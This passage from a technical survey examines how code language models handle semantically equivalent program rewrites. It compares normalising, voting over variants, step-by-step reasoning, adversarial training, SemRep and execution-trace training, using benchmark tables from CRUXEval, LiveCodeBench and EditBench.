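| Programs | Ordinary network | Trained on attacks | With normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
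| Rewritten in the 35 ways the normaliser covers | 21.1% | 30.8% | 73.7% |
| Rewritten in all 42 ways | 0.9% | 25.1% | 71.5% |
| Rewritten only in the 7 ways it doesn't cover | 21.1% | 26.2% | 49.9% |

Normalising works very well on the rewrites it covers and much less well on the others. It also lowers scores on unaltered programs by about 10 points, because it erases some details that help to identify the author.

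In principle, consistency and accuracy should not conflict in output prediction, since all the programs in a group have the same output. They can still conflict because models are less accurate with some names than with others. Numbered placeholder names lowered average accuracy on LiveCodeBench by 8 points when models answered directly, so a normaliser that gave every program such names would make predictions more consistent but less accurate. The loss should be much smaller for models that reason before answering.

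An unfamiliar code layout can also lower a model's performance. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that removing line breaks from C and C++ code lowered the performance of one specialised model, PDBERT, by about 6.9%. The standard form should therefore resemble code that is common in the model's training data.

No normaliser can merge all equivalent programs, because comparing its outputs would then decide whether any two programs are equivalent, which is impossible in general. The `while` version of `f` stays different unless somebody writes a rule for it. But a correct normaliser never merges two programs with different outputs. If someone changes `==` to `!=`, the change stays in the prompt, and whether the prediction reflects it still depends on the model.

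### Voting across several versions

You can make several equivalent variants of the program, ask the model about each in a separate conversation, and take the most common answer as the prediction.

Suppose the model is right on each version with probability 0.8 and its errors are independent. The chance that at least three of five answers are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94%.

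Consistency improves as well. Two single answers differ in correctness 32% of the time, while two separate five-way votes differ 11% of the time.

If the errors are fully shared, so that the model is right on all five versions or wrong on all five, voting leaves accuracy at 80%. Real cases lie between the two. Suppose the model is always right on half of the programs and right 60% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 80%, but voting over five versions raises it only to 84%. On programs where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, voting makes it wrong more often.

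Because of that last problem, voting over variants of a program is better than voting over repeats of the same question. If a misleading name makes the model give a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, and it answers correctly otherwise, a majority vote over five repeats will be right only 16% of the time. If some variants use a different name, the misleading one might not affect their votes.

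*Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding* (2021) describes adding a model's result on the original program to its average result on three transformed copies.

The best recent comparison concerns ordinary questions, not code. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, asked Claude 4.5 Haiku 2,400 questions from six benchmarks and took votes in several ways:

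| What varied between the votes | Gain over a single answer (points) | Questions on which the votes disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | +1.79 | 27.4% |
| Random typing errors | +1.25 | 37.8% |
| Nothing (same question repeated) | +0.92 | 22.8% |

Rewording beat repetition, as the argument predicts, but the gain was under 2 points, far below 14. The model must have repeated most of its errors across wordings. Typing errors produced the most disagreement but not the largest gain, probably because many of the new answers were wrong. For code, this suggests that renaming identifiers with ordinary words would work better than using random strings or rewrites that make the program longer to trace.

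Voting over rewordings of a question helped stronger models less. On a multilingual knowledge test, it added 2.75 percentage points to Haiku's score, 2 to Sonnet's and 0.25 to Opus's (one question out of 400). Haiku with voting (82.5%) still scored below a single answer from Sonnet (85.5%), so paying for a stronger model may be better value than voting.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska counted a program as solved if the model got any version right. Unlike voting, this requires the answer key to pick out the one right answer among several wrong ones.

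A vote can only cancel errors that vary between the versions, so a false comment copied into all five will mislead the model on all five. If the model overlooks a real change, such as a flipped operator, in most versions, the vote makes that mistake more consistent. Keeping the individual votes is useful because a three-to-two split is a warning sign that the winning answer alone doesn't show.

### Asking for more working

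Written steps and hidden reasoning greatly reduced the losses from pure rewrites, though less reliably those from misleading text. *CWM* (2025) gives an idea of the price. It describes Code World Model, an open model from Meta with 32 billion parameters, which can answer CRUXEval's questions in four ways:

| How the model answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 66.6% | not reported |
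| Directly, in the format of an execution trace | 58.1% | not reported |
| With a full line-by-line trace | 87.7% | 497 |
| With reasoning in ordinary language | 94.3% | 1,164 |

If a direct answer takes about 40 tokens, the reasoning uses as many tokens as 29 direct answers. But the gain is 28 points, and voting probably wouldn't match it if errors in output prediction are shared as much as those in the study by Kozodoi and colleagues.

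In *SemCoder*, Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) found that prompting code models to think step by step hardly improved their predictions of program output unless the models had been trained on that kind of reasoning. Most of those models had between 7 and 15 billion parameters.

Reasoning has an advantage over normalising because it isn't tied to a list of transformations. It should also preserve sensitivity to real changes, because a model that traces a program faithfully applies each operator's new meaning. But some reasoning models performed much worse with swapped operators, which shows that models don't always trace faithfully.

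### Training on rewritten programs

Researchers first tried to make predictions more consistent in models far smaller than current ones. ContraCode uses contrastive training, in which a model learns to give equivalent programs similar internal representations and other programs different ones. Without the second requirement, the model could satisfy the training objective by representing every program identically.

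Adversarial training searches for the rewrites that most harm a model's predictions and trains the model on them. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) uses eight transformations that leave holes in the program for a variable name or a piece of text. The holes can be filled at random or with whatever a search using the model's gradients finds most harmful.

The authorship experiment shows the weakness of adversarial training. The network trained on attacks scored about 60% against the attack used in training, but 25% against a more thorough search for combinations of the same transformations. Wang and colleagues had weakened the search to make training practical, but training still took more than 20 days, while normalising the whole dataset took under 12 hours.

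More recent work confirms that including variants in the training data helps with some tasks. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) reports that models that classify code or detect duplicated code became more robust without losing performance on ordinary programs. Training on the task alone seems to help less. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), models trained to judge equivalence on unaltered pairs kept their accuracy on such pairs but became only modestly more robust to rewrites.

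It's much less clear whether robustness learned on one task carries over to another. In their review, Asgari and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how combined transformations interact.

For output prediction, training can reward a model for giving the correct output for both the original program and its variant. Running the programs in a Python interpreter provides the correct outputs with little compute. Rewarding agreement alone would be a mistake, because a model could earn the reward by answering 0 every time. Adding programs with a flipped operator or condition to the training set would penalise a model for ignoring changes to what a program does.

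### SemRep: training a model to write the variants

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEMREP*, had the model produce equivalent programs itself. They started from QwQ-32B and used reinforcement learning in two stages:

1. The model rewrites a program. It earns a reward if the result compiles and a further reward if it gives the same results as the original on a set of tests. Exact copies don't count, but renaming does.
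2. The model learns to edit programs according to instructions, with rewards for making the requested change and for leaving other behaviour alone.

When the model later receives an editing task, it first writes an equivalent version of the program and then edits that version. In one example, the user wants a series of requests to run in parallel. The model first moves the code for a single request into a helper function, which makes the parallel version easier to write correctly.

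As a control, the researchers gave another copy of QwQ-32B the same number of training steps, all of them on editing. They then changed the documentation, syntax or layout of the programs in EditBench, a benchmark of real editing requests, and counted how many tasks kept the same test results:

| Model | Solved, original programs | Solved, rewritten programs | Same results on both |
|---|---|---|---|
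| QwQ-32B | 50.9% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| QwQ-32B, trained only on editing | 53.7% | 50.9% | 75.0% |
| o4-mini | 57.4% | 53.7% | 83.3% |
| SemRep | 57.4% | 53.7% | 88.9% |

All the percentages are consistent with a test of 108 tasks. If that is the test size, results changed after the rewrites on 27 tasks for the model trained only on editing and on 12 for SemRep. Accuracy alone does not show this difference in robustness, because each model lost a net three or four tasks.

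The improvement in robustness over the equally trained baseline is 13.9 points, or 18.5% in relative terms. The abstract gives it as 6.7%, which matches the comparison with o4-mini (88.9 / 83.3 = 1.067). With 108 tasks, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the improvement over the baseline is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Part of SemRep's gain in consistency might have nothing to do with rewriting. Li and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and don't report how often results change when a model edits the identical program twice. If the training made SemRep's edits less variable in general, SemRep would look more consistent under any comparison. The syntax changes come from NatGen, whose transformations failed a manual check by Hort and colleagues, so some of the variants may not be equivalent.

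SemRep's training rewards any equivalent program rather than a fixed list of rewrites, which is a reason to hope its robustness generalises. The benchmark also requires the model to make real changes on request, but this is a different task from noticing a change somebody else has made. Li and colleagues tested code editing and optimisation, not output prediction.

### Training on execution traces

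Ordinary training data consists mostly of code as text, without the values that variables take when it runs. Training on traces supplies those values.

For SemCoder, Ding and colleagues ran a large set of synthetic Python programs and had GPT-4o-mini explain each run in ordinary language. They kept an explanation only if it ended in the true output. They also included explanations that reason backwards from an output to a possible input. The resulting 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 65.1% on CRUXEval's output predictions, compared with 41.2% for DeepSeek-Coder, the model they started from.

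Explanations worked better than raw traces. With the same starting model and programs, explanations reached 63.5% on CRUXEval, while the best format that only listed variables' values reached 55.6%. On LiveCodeBench, explanations reached 58.5% and the best such format 39.9%. However, Ding and colleagues read the explanations and found that checking only the final output lets some faulty reasoning through. In the first version of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study, experts judged that 16% of SemCoder's correct predictions rested on flawed reasoning.

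Meta used the same principle on a much larger scale for Code World Model. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), the model's traces come from more than 120 million functions, as well as code repositories and contest solutions. *Debugging code world models* (2026) shows that each trace alternates between the line that runs and the values of the local variables, with two dots standing for a value that hasn't changed. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) extends the approach to 14 languages with 1.3 million traced programs. It ran every file three times and discarded about 75% of the files because their traces were empty or differed between runs.

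This training can't reward a model for ignoring real changes, because a flipped operator produces a different trace. It also isn't tied to particular rewrites. But it doesn't make all equivalent programs equally easy to predict. On `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, the original `f` executes 13 lines and the `while` version executes 22. If a model made a fatal error on 1% of lines, it would get the original right 88% of the time and the `while` version 80% of the time, even with no bias towards either.

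Nearly all the published gains are in accuracy. Thimmaiah and colleagues call it an implicit hypothesis that models internalise a language's rules from such training. *CWM* reports trace predictions for CRUXEval's original programs, not rewritten ones.

SemCoder is the exception, because Orvalho and Kwiatkowska included it in their tests. Its individual predictions changed more than its overall accuracy did. In the first version of their paper, none of the five rewrites changed its accuracy by more than 6 points on either benchmark, and renaming changed it by only one point. But renaming also let SemCoder solve nearly a quarter of the LiveCodeBench programs it had originally got wrong, so it must have lost many of its right answers too. We don't know how many of these changes were noise.

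We also don't know whether the training made SemCoder more or less consistent, since the study didn't include DeepSeek-Coder. This would be easy to test because both models are public and small. Someone could run each one twice on every CRUXEval program, its renamed copy and a copy with one operator flipped. If training on execution makes a model more consistent, SemCoder should have less excess disagreement than DeepSeek-Coder after renaming, and should give the correct new answer at least as often as DeepSeek-Coder after the flip.
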